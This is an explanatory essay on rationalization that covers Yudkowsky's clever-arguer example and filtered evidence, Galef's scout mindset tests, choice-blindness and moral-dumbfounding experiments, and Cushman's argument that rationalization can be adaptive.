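# Rationalization: finding reasons for a conclusion already reached

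## How does rationalizing differ from reasoning?

Rationalization is finding reasons for a conclusion already reached on other grounds. Someone buys an expensive coat on impulse and works out on the way home that it will last ten years and so cost less per winter than a cheap one. The calculation may be correct, but it played no part in the purchase. People often come to believe the case they have built. A belief can therefore be well supported by arguments that did not lead to it, and it is easy to confuse how good the arguments are with where the belief came from.

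Rationalization overlaps with motivated reasoning and confabulation. In motivated reasoning, what a person wants to conclude biases how they search for and weigh evidence. The shopper did this if she skipped the bad reviews while still deciding. Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own reasons or past without meaning to deceive. The shopper is confabulating if she later sincerely tells a friend that she chose the coat because it would last. Rationalization need not be sincere at the start. LessWrong's *Rationalization*, a reference entry on a web forum about reasoning, describes a deliberate form, in which a person knowingly composes arguments for one side, and another that happens too fast to notice. Most of the writers below start from beliefs, though the psychologist Fiery Cushman starts from actions.

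Ernest Jones, a young British doctor, made an early psychological use of the word in the spring of 1908, when he read a short paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" to the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg. Sigmund Freud, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), credited the paper with giving psychoanalysis "an indispensable term". In the paper, which opens his *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (1913), Jones argued that people feel bound to give a connected, logical account of themselves, and that when the true account is unwelcome they supply a false one with "a plausible ring of rationality". One of his examples is a man who grows up among Baptists. He dislikes the idea of believing something merely because his friends do, so he begins what seems to him a dispassionate examination of the evidence, already persuaded of the answer. Afterwards he takes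 offence if anyone suggests that he is a Baptist because his father was. Another example is valerian, a foul-smelling drug that doctors had for centuries given for hysteria, on the theory that the smell drove a wandering womb back into place. Jones's contemporaries no longer believed the theory but still prescribed the drug, and taught students that it worked as an "antispasmodic".

Jones offered these two examples as illustrations and measured nothing. Even if he was right about both, the man's upbringing does not settle whether Baptist doctrine is true, nor does the history of valerian settle whether it works. Jones did not always separate why people hold a belief from whether it is true. In the preface to the same book, he listed "rationalisations" among the reactions he thought Freud's conclusions were bound to provoke.

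### The two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, stated the idea more precisely in three posts at the end of September 2007. The first, "The Bottom Line", tells a story about an auction.

Two sealed boxes, A and B, are for sale, and exactly one holds a diamond. Outward signs give some evidence of which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp more often than empty ones do, and a shiny surface may suggest an empty box. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more, and the owner of B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond. The arguer then fills in the lines above with signs that favour B, such as its blue stamp, its lighter weight and the shininess of A, and leaves out any that favour A.

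A second person, the curious inquirer, wants to know which box holds the diamond. The inquirer lists every sign on both boxes, works out what the signs imply together, and writes at the bottom of the page that there is an 85% probability that box B has the diamond.

The two sheets may look much alike. Yudkowsky asks how much the bottom line, his name for the conclusion, is worth as evidence on its own. If the auction ran thousands of times with different boxes, B would hold the diamond in some fraction of the runs in which the arguer wrote "B". That fraction depends on what made the arguer write "B", which here was the bidding. The arguer fills in the upper lines after the conclusion and the diamond's location are already fixed, so nothing written there can raise the fraction. If the owners cannot read the signs themselves, the conclusion is evidence about their finances but not about the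 boxes. (Yudkowsky allows that there could be some link, for example if owners who fear that their box is a poor one bid higher.) The inquirer's figure is evidence about the diamond, because different signs would have led to a different figure.

The arguer and the audience can be the same person. A driver hears the brakes squeal, does not want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. Those reasons have no effect on the brakes, so the driver's chance of surviving depends on how good the rule that picked the conclusion is. In this case the rule is something like "never repair anything expensive".

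Yudkowsky's *Rationalization* (2007) distinguishes the two by direction. Reasoning moves forward from evidence to a conclusion the reasoner does not yet know, while rationalization starts with a fixed conclusion and works backward, choosing only which arguments to write down. Yudkowsky therefore thought the word itself misleading, "as if 'lying' were called 'truthization'". One can also recognise reasoning by the reasoner's expectations. Someone writing the case for a claim knows in advance which side the arguments will favour, but someone really inquiring into it cannot expect, on average, to become surer of it. If they did expect that, they should already be surer.

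### Ten signs and a missing three

Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The boxes carry ten independent signs, each of which points to the right box with probability 0.6. A sign that points to B is therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if B holds the diamond as if A does. This number is the sign's likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For independent signs, the ratios multiply. Suppose seven signs favour B and three favour A.

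| What the listener goes on | Odds for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten signs | 1.5⁷ ÷ 1.5³ = 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1 | 84% |
| The seven favourable signs, at face value | 1.5⁷, about 17 to 1 | 94% |
| The same seven, knowing that ten exist | 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1 | 84% |
| Only the conclusion that the highest bidder bought | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The listener who gets back to 84% reasons that an arguer paid by B's owner would have mentioned anything in B's favour, so the three missing signs must favour A. The arguer's conclusion does not change the odds. The arguer would have written "B" whichever box held the diamond, so the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1. An inquirer who instead always named the box with more signs in its favour, and tossed a coin to break ties, would be right about 73% of the time.

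Taking the arguer at face value misleads a listener more as the number of signs grows. Even when B is empty, about four signs in ten will point to it. With a hundred signs, an arguer could truthfully list forty that point to B, and a listener who multiplied together the odds from each would reach odds of eleven million to one in favour of the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) discusses filtered evidence, which is evidence that someone has selected to favour one side before passing it on. The remedy is to reason from the fact that a speaker with a particular rule for choosing what to report said this, rather than from the reported evidence alone. In the post's example, a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips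 came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

Real listeners seldom know how many signs there are. In the comments under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky says that the listener's probability should rise with each point the arguer makes and then drop when the arguer says "therefore", because there are no more points to come. In the ten-sign example, suppose the arguer gives the favourable signs in no particular order. A listener who has just heard the seventh, and thinks there may be more, should be at about 87%, and should fall to 84% when the arguer stops. If the arguer stopped after three, the listener should end up at 16%, so a weak case from a motivated advocate counts against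 the advocate's side.

A hired advocate's case can therefore provide some evidence, even though the conclusion they were hired to argue for provides none. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) argues, against "The Bottom Line", that a convincing argument is usually harder to build for a false claim than for a true one, so the existence of one is weak evidence for the claim. The figures support this for ten signs, where an advocate for an empty box will usually run short. They also show that the point can fail when there are hundreds of signs, because anyone can then fill a page. The listener then has to ask how long a list the advocate of a false claim could have produced.

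Yudkowsky limits this correction to people hearing one side for the first time, who can reasonably infer that signs have been left out. Someone who already knows the best points on their own side has no reason to imagine more of them, and has to give a new fact that counts against that side its full weight, whoever mentions it. He therefore warns against treating "that argument was filtered" as a reason to ignore opponents.

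### Starting from a guess

Plenty of good inquiry seems to begin with a conclusion. A commenter under *Rationalization* imagines Einstein arriving at relativity and then trying to work out how he got there. On this view, looking for the reasons behind an intuition is a way to recover what went into it and check whether that holds up. *Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong post by gRR, turns this idea into a general objection. gRR says that an argument has no direction without a conclusion in view, and describes reaching a conclusion by intuition, searching for a chain of reasons to support it, and then checking for faulty parts to change or discard.

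The reply in the comments is that a conclusion is not yet a bottom line if the search can still overturn it, because the process of choosing it hasn't finished. One should judge that whole process, including the checking. gRR accepted this. For example, one commenter who faced a hard decision picked an option more or less at random and spent hours defending it in imaginary arguments with family and colleagues. It was too difficult to defend, so the commenter tried the other option. That one was easier to argue for, and some of the arguments for it were compelling, so the commenter changed the decision.

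A search supports a conclusion only to the extent that right guesses are more likely to survive it than wrong ones. The reply's test, whether the search could change the conclusion, is necessary but not sufficient, because a search that rejected right and wrong guesses equally often would pass it and add nothing. Suppose a first guess between the two boxes is right half the time, and checking never rejects a right guess. If checking catches no wrong guesses, a surviving guess still has a 50% chance of being right, however long the checking took. If it catches half of them, the chance rises to 67%, and if it catches nine in ten, to 91%.

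Mathematicians can start from the theorem they hope to prove because checking a proof catches nearly every error, and a valid proof is valid even if someone went looking for it. A commenter on gRR's post noted that bad arguments are harder to expose outside mathematics, so working back from a conclusion is both easier and more harmful there. gRR placed the danger at the third step, where people stop checking a favoured conclusion too soon, or replace its failed arguments with new ones without doing the same for the alternatives. People who do this would still sincerely say they were open to changing their minds.

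### Soldiers, scouts and five tests

*The Scout Mindset* (2021), by Julia Galef, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, distinguishes two ways of reasoning. A person in soldier mindset reasons as if defending a position, while a person in scout mindset tries to see what is there, even if it is unwelcome. Soldier mindset is Galef's term for what psychologists call directionally motivated reasoning. When we reason this way, we ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim we hope is true and look for reasons to accept it, but we ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim we hope is false and look for reasons to reject it. Walter Foley, in *Julia Galef's "The Scout Mindset"*, traces Galef's summary of this process to the psychologist Tom Gilovich.

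Each question can feel fair, but a person who switches between them accepts a weak sign for B and rejects an equally weak sign for A. They end up in the position of the listener at 94%, but worse off, because they don't know that anyone has filtered the evidence.

Galef's main historical example is Alfred Dreyfus, the Jewish officer whom the French army convicted of spying for Germany in the 1890s. According to Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022), investigators accepted a handwriting expert who matched Dreyfus to an incriminating document, and dismissed a second expert, who disagreed, because he had connections to Jewish bankers. When the leaks resumed while Dreyfus was in prison, his prosecutors concluded that a new traitor had similar handwriting. Galef stresses that the officers did not set out to frame an innocent man and believed they were following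 the evidence.

Her remedy includes five thought experiments. Each asks for a second verdict on a case that differs only in something that should not matter.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Double standard | Would I judge this behaviour the same way in someone else, or in the other party? |
| Outsider | What would I expect another person to do if they stepped into my situation? |
| Conformity | If the people I agree with changed their minds, would I still hold this view? |
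| Selective sceptic | How credible would I find this evidence if it supported the other side? |
| Status quo | If I did not already have my present situation, would I choose it? |

Galef describes applying the selective sceptic test to herself. While working on her book, she came across a study claiming that soldier mindset makes people successful, checked its methods and found plenty of flaws. Then, "somewhat grudgingly", she imagined the same study with the opposite result, and realised that she would have been pleased and looked for a place to put it in her book. The flaws were real, but she saw that she had been accepting studies that supported her view without looking for any. She went back over the ones she had planned to cite, now with some chance of catching errors on her own side, and dropped most of them.

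A mismatch between the two verdicts is a reason to look again, but it does not always reveal bias. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: The Scout Mindset*, gives several innocent explanations. It is reasonable to believe a friend who reports a coyote in the California hills and doubt one who reports a polar bear, because the first claim was more likely from the start. People may prefer what they have because switching is expensive, and the popularity of a choice is often some evidence that it is not a terrible mistake. The Motte's *Book Review: The Scout Mindset*, from the archive of a discussion forum, objects to applying the double standard test to politicians' adultery, because one may fairly judge a campaigner for family values more harshly for the hypocrisy. The same review reports Galef's own caution that thought experiments cannot show what is true.

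Galef's evidence that the tests make people's beliefs more accurate comes from cases like her own and from years of teaching. Alexander says that the Center for Applied Rationality ran dozens of workshops over about a decade to see which techniques seemed to stick, and that research on what works is still going on. This is testimony from people who chose to work on their reasoning, so it cannot separate the effect of the tests from the effect of wanting to be accurate. The evidence that knowledge alone does not stop people from rationalizing is firmer. The Motte's review recounts a survey by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan in which about 33% of both liberals and conservatives with the lowest scientific literacy accepted human-caused global warming. Among the most scientifically literate, nearly all liberals accepted it, but only 20% of conservatives did. That is a reason to try something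 other than teaching facts, though it does not show that thought experiments work.

People also have to remember to use these tests. Galef told the podcast MBS.works (2021) that people who accept in general that they are biased still find it very hard to notice when they are rationalizing. The second verdict in each test is also a prediction about oneself, which may be wrong. Other people can sometimes avoid this problem by actually changing the circumstances. When Galef was a child, her older cousin Shoshana played her a song and called it a favourite. Galef said it was her favourite too, and Shoshana then said it was her own least favourite. Alexander quotes this story along with Galef's account of how Barack Obama, as president, would pretend to have dropped a view that an adviser had just agreed with, then ask the adviser to explain why the view was true.

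## How often do people invent their reasons?

To show that someone has invented a reason, a psychologist has to know what really caused the action or judgment. Psychologists rarely know this in ordinary life, so they have studied unusual patients, rigged people's choices and written stories that rule out the obvious reasons. These studies leave little doubt that people can invent reasons fluently and sometimes believe them, but none measures how often people do so in daily life.

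### Split brains and stockings

The most dramatic cases are split-brain patients, who have had the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain cut, usually to control severe epilepsy. The right half guides the left hand, but speech depends mostly on the left half, which after the operation no longer receives direct information about what the right half is doing. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) recounts that when the left hand does something, the patient readily makes up an explanation. Michael Gazzaniga, who studied these patients from the early 1960s, came to think that everyone has an "interpreter", a part of the mind that keeps explaining behaviour whose causes it cannot observe.

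Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, replies that such patients suggest people can invent reasons, but cannot show that ordinary people do so all the time. Surgery has cut the patients off from the information they would need to give a true answer, which people with intact brains may usually have.

Some experiments suggest that even people with intact brains often don't know why they act as they do. In 1966 Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave volunteers electric shocks. Some first took a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and a fluttering stomach, which shocks also cause. These volunteers tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 25% of them agreed that they had done this. One of the rest suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios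 as a boy. Nisbett and Timothy Wilson later argued that people who explain themselves this way are picking a plausible explanation from those common in their culture, much as an onlooker would, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. The explanation they pick can still happen to be right.

Wilson and Nisbett also asked 52 shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pairs on the right, but gave reasons other than position. Stafford accepts this result but argues that failing to name a cause of one's choice does not show that one's reasons are hidden from oneself. The effect of position appears only when someone compares all the shoppers' choices, and each shopper knew only her own. She might have looked along the row and kept the last pair because nothing was wrong with it. She could know that was her reason without thinking of it as a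 preference for the right. Stafford adds that it is impossible to say which of several identical pairs is best, and that giving an implausible answer and defending it can be rational. The study therefore does not show whether the shoppers believed the reasons they gave.

### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand each person the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants reported 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting everything they said in interviews afterwards raised the figure to 26% at most. The researchers used the term "choice blindness"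 for accepting and explaining an option one did not choose.

Some of the explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, so they could not have been the original reason. A few clearly referred to the face the person had really chosen, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from the rest in emotion, detail or certainty. Johansson and colleagues noted that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on people's explanations of their untampered choices too. But true and invented explanations can sound alike if people simply describe the attractive features of whatever face they are holding. The description may then give their real reason when they are holding the face they chose, but not when the faces have been swapped.

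The 13% also includes only the swaps people reported, and someone can notice a swap and keep quiet. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran a computer version with 77 students and staged a Windows error partway through. An actor playing a researcher either fixed it confidently or admitted that he didn't know how. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, against 11% of the others. The groups had not differed before the error, and by the last swap they no longer differed significantly. In two further experiments, people led to expect incompetence were also slightly more likely to reject the face they had actually chosen. That suggests they had become more willing to object, rather than better at spotting swaps.

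*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a study from the University of Tübingen, tested more directly whether participants who said nothing had noticed the swaps. In each of two experiments, people chose between pairs of pictures on a screen, and the computer swapped eight of their choices. Participants looked at the picture they had supposedly chosen for five seconds before explaining the choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

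| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps reported at the time or picked out afterwards | 92% | 72% |
| Swaps never reported | 7% | 26% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

(The researchers set aside a few ambiguous remarks, so the second and third rows do not quite add up to 100%.)

With the colour photographs, people's pupils widened on swaps they did not report at the time, and the researchers could detect no difference in widening between these and the swaps people did report. Ten of the 41 participants reported none of the swaps at the time but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. One participant responded to the first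 two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway.

If these eight knew at the time that the pictures were wrong, they were inventing reasons but not confabulating, because they were not mistaken about their own minds. Someone who plays along knows which picture they chose and gives the answer the task seems to call for, but may use the same words as someone who is confabulating. The unreported swaps in 2005 could include both kinds of answer, although few of those participants said they had noticed, even when interviewed afterwards.

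The Tübingen results do not rule out choice blindness, and the second experiment shows why it is hard to measure. Participants never reported 26% of the swapped faces, but they also later failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported aloud, so someone may notice a swap and then forget it. Someone who has just learned about the swaps can also look at a pair and infer a swap they hadn't noticed from which picture they prefer. Participants' pupils widened even at swapped faces they never reported, but this does not settle whether they noticed the swaps, because an earlier study had interpreted such widening as a sign of mental effort without awareness. With the colour photographs, there were only 16 usable recordings of swaps that people never reported, and the widening on those was not statistically significant.

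People in Tübingen also had more chances to speak up than those in 2005, and reporting rose as the swaps went on. Only 10 of the 41 people in the first experiment reported the first swap, though 31 picked it out later. They were also using a computer, which can malfunction, whereas people in 2005 could object only by doubting their own memory or challenging the person across the table. Dealing with a person gives people more reason to stay silent, but it may also persuade more of them that they chose the face in their hand.

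### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

According to Haidt's social intuitionist model, moral judgments usually come from intuition, and reasoning follows to justify them. Haidt defines an intuition as a sense of good or bad that appears in the mind without any awareness of having worked it out. Reasoning happens in steps, and the reasoner is aware of at least some of them.

One of Haidt's examples helps to explain the model's six links. A woman hears that a man named Robert mistreated a friend, and she immediately feels that he behaved badly (intuitive judgment). She then looks for arguments to support this verdict (post hoc reasoning) and shares them with other people, which may trigger new intuitions in them (reasoned persuasion). Her verdict may also sway her friends without any argument, simply because it is hers (social persuasion). Haidt thinks the other two links operate less often.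 She might reason her way to a conclusion that overrides her first feeling (reasoned judgment), or imagine Robert's side of the story and have a competing feeling (private reflection).

Haidt gives four arguments against treating reasoning as the usual cause of moral judgment. First, most judgments of other people involve fast, automatic evaluation, and impressions formed from five seconds of someone's behaviour almost match those formed with more time. Second, when people reason about something they care about, they tend to argue like lawyers. In one experiment, students with strong views on the death penalty accepted evidence for their own side uncritically and scrutinised the rest. Third, people explain their actions with plausible theories, as the shock experiment suggests, so the reasons they give for a moral judgment need not have caused it. Fourth, moral behaviour is more closely related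 to emotion than to skill in moral reasoning. Patients with damage to the part of the brain behind the bridge of the nose still know the moral rules, but they lose much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions.

Much of this evidence comes from outside morality, and Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. The students were defending opinions they already held, so their bias does not show how they formed them. The brain-damaged patients are awkward evidence for a theory of judgment, because by Haidt's own account they solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally but have trouble with real decisions.

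The model gives argument a larger role than its reputation suggests. Two friends who disagree about Robert can reach agreement by arguing, especially if one of them had no strong feeling to begin with. If both start with strong and opposite intuitions, as in a debate about abortion, they may end up further apart. Haidt thinks arguments persuade by getting people to see and feel something new, as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech did, and seldom by logical force. So an argument can change someone's mind even if it played no part in the judgment of the person making it.

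### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy asked 31 students at the University of Virginia whether this was OK, and an interviewer then challenged the reasons of those who objected. At first 20% said it was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others eventually admitted they could not explain their verdict but insisted they were sure of it, a response Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

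The interviewer could rule out inbreeding and hurt feelings only if the students believed the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found its claims, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

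Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. Nineteen of the 21 heard a counterargument that ended by assuring them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, 13 of them after hearing the counterargument. These people were dumbfounded by Haidt's signs. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible, so the experiment itself had influenced their answers, as it had influenced the silent participants in Tübingen.

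Royzman and colleagues ran a stricter test, giving 53 students a series of surveys weeks apart. They counted a student as having no reason to object only if the student believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had disapproved of the act, compared with 32 of the other 39. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict and another changed her principle. A third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

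This shows that nearly everyone who disapproved had a reason available, but not that the reason led them to disapprove. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have inferred the harm from their sense that the act was wrong. Their belief in the harm would then be a rationalization, even if they held it sincerely.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, illustrate this objection with a story. Pat decides against swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat replies "Yeah exactly!", endorsing a reason that had nothing to do with his decision. Across their three studies, 98 of the 183 people who finally said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong also endorsed one of the beliefs that Royzman and colleagues had treated as a reason to condemn them. Endorsing such a belief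 is therefore poor evidence that it produced a judgment.

McHugh and colleagues used a stricter test of whether someone had a reason. In their first study, people had to both endorse the reason and state it in their own words. In the other two, anyone who appealed to harm also had to apply the same principle elsewhere, for example by condemning boxing and contact sports. The table gives the share of each full sample who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", before and after the researchers excluded those who counted as having a reason.

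| Sample | Before exclusions | After Royzman's exclusions | After McHugh's exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 people | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| 111 people | 19% | 2% | 9% |
| 502 people | 18% | 2% | 14% |

The answer depends heavily on what counts as having a reason. The sports test seems too strict, since someone can think it wrong to risk damaging a family for one night's fun and still accept the risks of rugby. Only one of the 111 people in the second study passed it. On the other hand, McHugh and colleagues counted "it's just wrong" as a statement of principle. If they had counted it as dumbfounding, 50 more people in the largest sample would have joined the 88 who said they could not think of a reason. These results come from a story written to take people's reasons away, so they are a poor guide to how often people lack reasons for their everyday moral judgments.

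Researchers can test whether a reason affects a judgment by changing the reason and seeing whether the judgment changes. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, did this with a version of the Julie and Mark story in which the two are first cousins. They proposed that people may condemn a risky act even when it turns out well, as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Some participants read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing, while others read about three irrelevant changes, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Those who read about possible harms rated the act as slightly more wrong (5.04 against 4.57 on a seven-point scale). A second story, about a laboratory assistant who eats human flesh, gave a similar result.

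The experiment shows that considering risk can change a judgment, but not that the original judgment was based on risk. Haidt could also say that reading about a pregnancy or a damaged relationship had prompted a new intuition. In an earlier experiment by Stanley and colleagues, how wrong people rated the cousins' behavior correlated more strongly with their disgust (0.80) than with the risk they perceived (0.61), though neither correlation shows which came first.

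Arguments against a judgment seem to have less effect. In the largest study by McHugh and colleagues, 42 of 502 people changed their verdict after reading counterarguments, and about half of those moved only from "wrong" to "neutral". Stanley and colleagues cite a 2018 study of moral dilemmas in which people rarely changed their minds after considering reasons against their first decision, and often became more confident in it. They also cite a 2015 study by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel, in which many people did change a moral judgment after being reminded of a particular moral principle they agreed with.

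## Can rationalization be useful?

People sometimes revise their beliefs and desires to fit what they have just done. This can add a second mistake to the first, as when someone who wants cookies and knows they are in the kitchen walks into the living room by mistake, then decides they never wanted cookies. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) asked why natural selection would have favoured minds that work this way. He argued that many actions come from instincts, habits and social norms rather than from reasoning or error. These usually guide behaviour well, so people can learn from the resulting actions by working out what would have made them reasonable. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article with 26 commentaries, many of them critical, and his response.

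### Recoiling from a snake

In Cushman's account, an instinct, habit or norm first produces an action. The person then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and adopts them. In one of his examples, a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. When she tries to explain her reaction, she may conclude that snakes are dangerous.

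She could also conclude that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain the recoil equally well. Cushman deals with this by treating the second step as a rough form of Bayesian inference, in which a person combines new evidence with what they already thought likely:

P(desire, belief | action) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire, belief)

The probability that someone has a particular desire and belief, given their action, is proportional to the probability that a person with that desire and belief would act that way, multiplied by the probability of having them before we consider the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman wants to avoid injury and has three beliefs to choose from.

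| Belief about snakes | Probability before the recoil | Chance of recoiling if she believed it | Probability after the recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are harmless | 80% | 5% | 18% |
| They have a dangerous bite | 19.99% | 90% | 82% |
| They shoot crossbows | 0.01% | 90% | 0.04% |

The explanation she settles on for her behaviour is false, because she had no belief about snakebites when she recoiled. But she has gained a true belief about snakes, which is why Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction".

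Older theories explain such changes of mind differently. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people find it unpleasant when their actions clash with their beliefs or desires, so they change the beliefs or desires. Cushman accepts the evidence for this, but says it leaves open why people find the clash unpleasant, just as explaining eating by hunger leaves open why hunger evolved. Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception holds that people infer what they think by watching what they do. Cushman thinks they are often creating new beliefs rather than discovering hidden ones.

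The woman already avoids snakes, but Cushman argues that believing they are dangerous gives her flexibility. He illustrates this with a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants. A mother who only follows the taboo will not eat them, but one who concludes that they are dangerous can also work out that she should not touch them, give them to her baby or feed them to sick people.

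Cushman calls this kind of transfer representational exchange. It passes information between the systems that guide behaviour, such as habit, instinct and reasoning. Information can also go the other way, from reasoning to habit. A downhill skier who has walked the course rehearses it in her hotel room until she can ski it at nearly 80 miles an hour without planning each turn.

He calls rationalization rational in two senses. It is adaptive, meaning that it benefits people on average. It also approximates the rational inference in the formula. Neither sense requires the person's explanation of their own behaviour to be true.

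The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer dispute the Fijian example. Cushman writes that most mothers avoid the seafood simply because of the norm, but in interviews for the original study, most of them said it could harm their babies. They might have formed this belief by explaining their own compliance, as Cushman's theory implies, but they might also have learned it along with the taboo, in which case they had a reason to comply from the start.

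### When the instinct is wrong

The theory depends on the behaviour being adaptive. In the snake example, the figures of 90% and 5% describe how someone would act on each belief. The accuracy of the woman's resulting belief depends instead on how often her instinct makes her recoil from dangerous and from harmless animals. If she recoils from 90% of dangerous kinds and 5% of harmless ones, she is right to move from 20% to 82%. If she recoils from both equally often, the recoil has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 20%, but the inference will still take her to 82%. Working backward from an action, which Yudkowsky took to be the mark of rationalization, can therefore lead to a true belief, but only if whatever produced the action was already responding to the facts.

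A belief inferred from an adaptive action may still be false. The Fijian taboo also covers several harmless relatives of the toxic species. A mother loses little by avoiding the harmless species too, but she would be wrong to conclude that they are poisonous.

Rationalizing the same impulse repeatedly can also exaggerate a belief. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford, with Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka, imagines a dog walker who takes the road instead of the river path, partly for reasons outside her awareness, and concludes that she is afraid of the river. The next day she has both the original impulse and the new fear. She avoids the river again, finds that her fear does not fully explain this, and becomes more afraid. Stanford and colleagues argue that she could end up terrified. Similarly, if the woman with the snake treated a second recoil as new evidence, she would go from 82% to about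 99%, even though both recoils came from the same instinct.

Stephen Weinberg, an economist of public policy, and Jonathan Weinberg, a philosopher, doubt that the premise holds for many important modern decisions. People usually save for retirement only once and get little feedback until it is too late. Someone might save little because they see older colleagues relying on generous pensions, without realising that this is the reason, and then invent a justification. If their own pension is less generous, the mistake will be expensive, and Weinberg and Weinberg point out that the justification makes the mistake harder to find because it leaves out the colleagues' influence.

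Cushman defends the premise by asking readers to imagine a child who ignores all inherited practice and works out for herself how to bake bread. An obedient apprentice would make a better loaf. He grants that the world now changes faster than it did when rationalization evolved, and that many traditions are morally abhorrent. The example gives more support to inherited ways of baking than to inherited ways of choosing a pension, because generations of bakers could taste their failures.

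### One per cent of a scale

If people rationalize in order to learn from their actions, their beliefs and preferences should change noticeably after they act. Stafford recalculated the size of the change in three experiments, of which Cushman cites the first and third. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to choose between two things they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then to rate them again. In 1959, in the founding demonstration of cognitive dissonance, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students $1 or $20 to tell someone that a tedious task was enjoyable. The students who got $1, and so had less excuse for saying it, later rated the task as more enjoyable. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to pick one of two nonsense words and told them they had thereby made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, although the experimenters had assigned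 the destination at random.

| Experiment | Average difference in ratings | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sharot and colleagues, 2010 | 0.07 on a 6-point scale | about 1% |
| Brehm, 1956 | 0.9 on an 8-point scale | about 11% |
| Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959 | 1.4 on an 11-point scale | about 13% |

Stafford concludes that rationalization is real but that the evidence for its power is much weaker than psychologists often suggest. A small shift can still matter when two options are nearly equal, and Cushman notes that people choose an item more often after choosing it once. But none of the three experiments shows people abandoning a firm belief for its opposite.

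In his response, Cushman says that standard experiments may understate the effect. To show that an action caused a change of attitude, psychologists trick people into acting at random, so people have nothing to learn from the action. Someone who is told that they subliminally chose Greece may look for a reason, find none, and sensibly attribute the choice to chance. The same person might have more to discover if they were looking at brochures in a travel agency and felt strongly drawn to Greece without knowing why.

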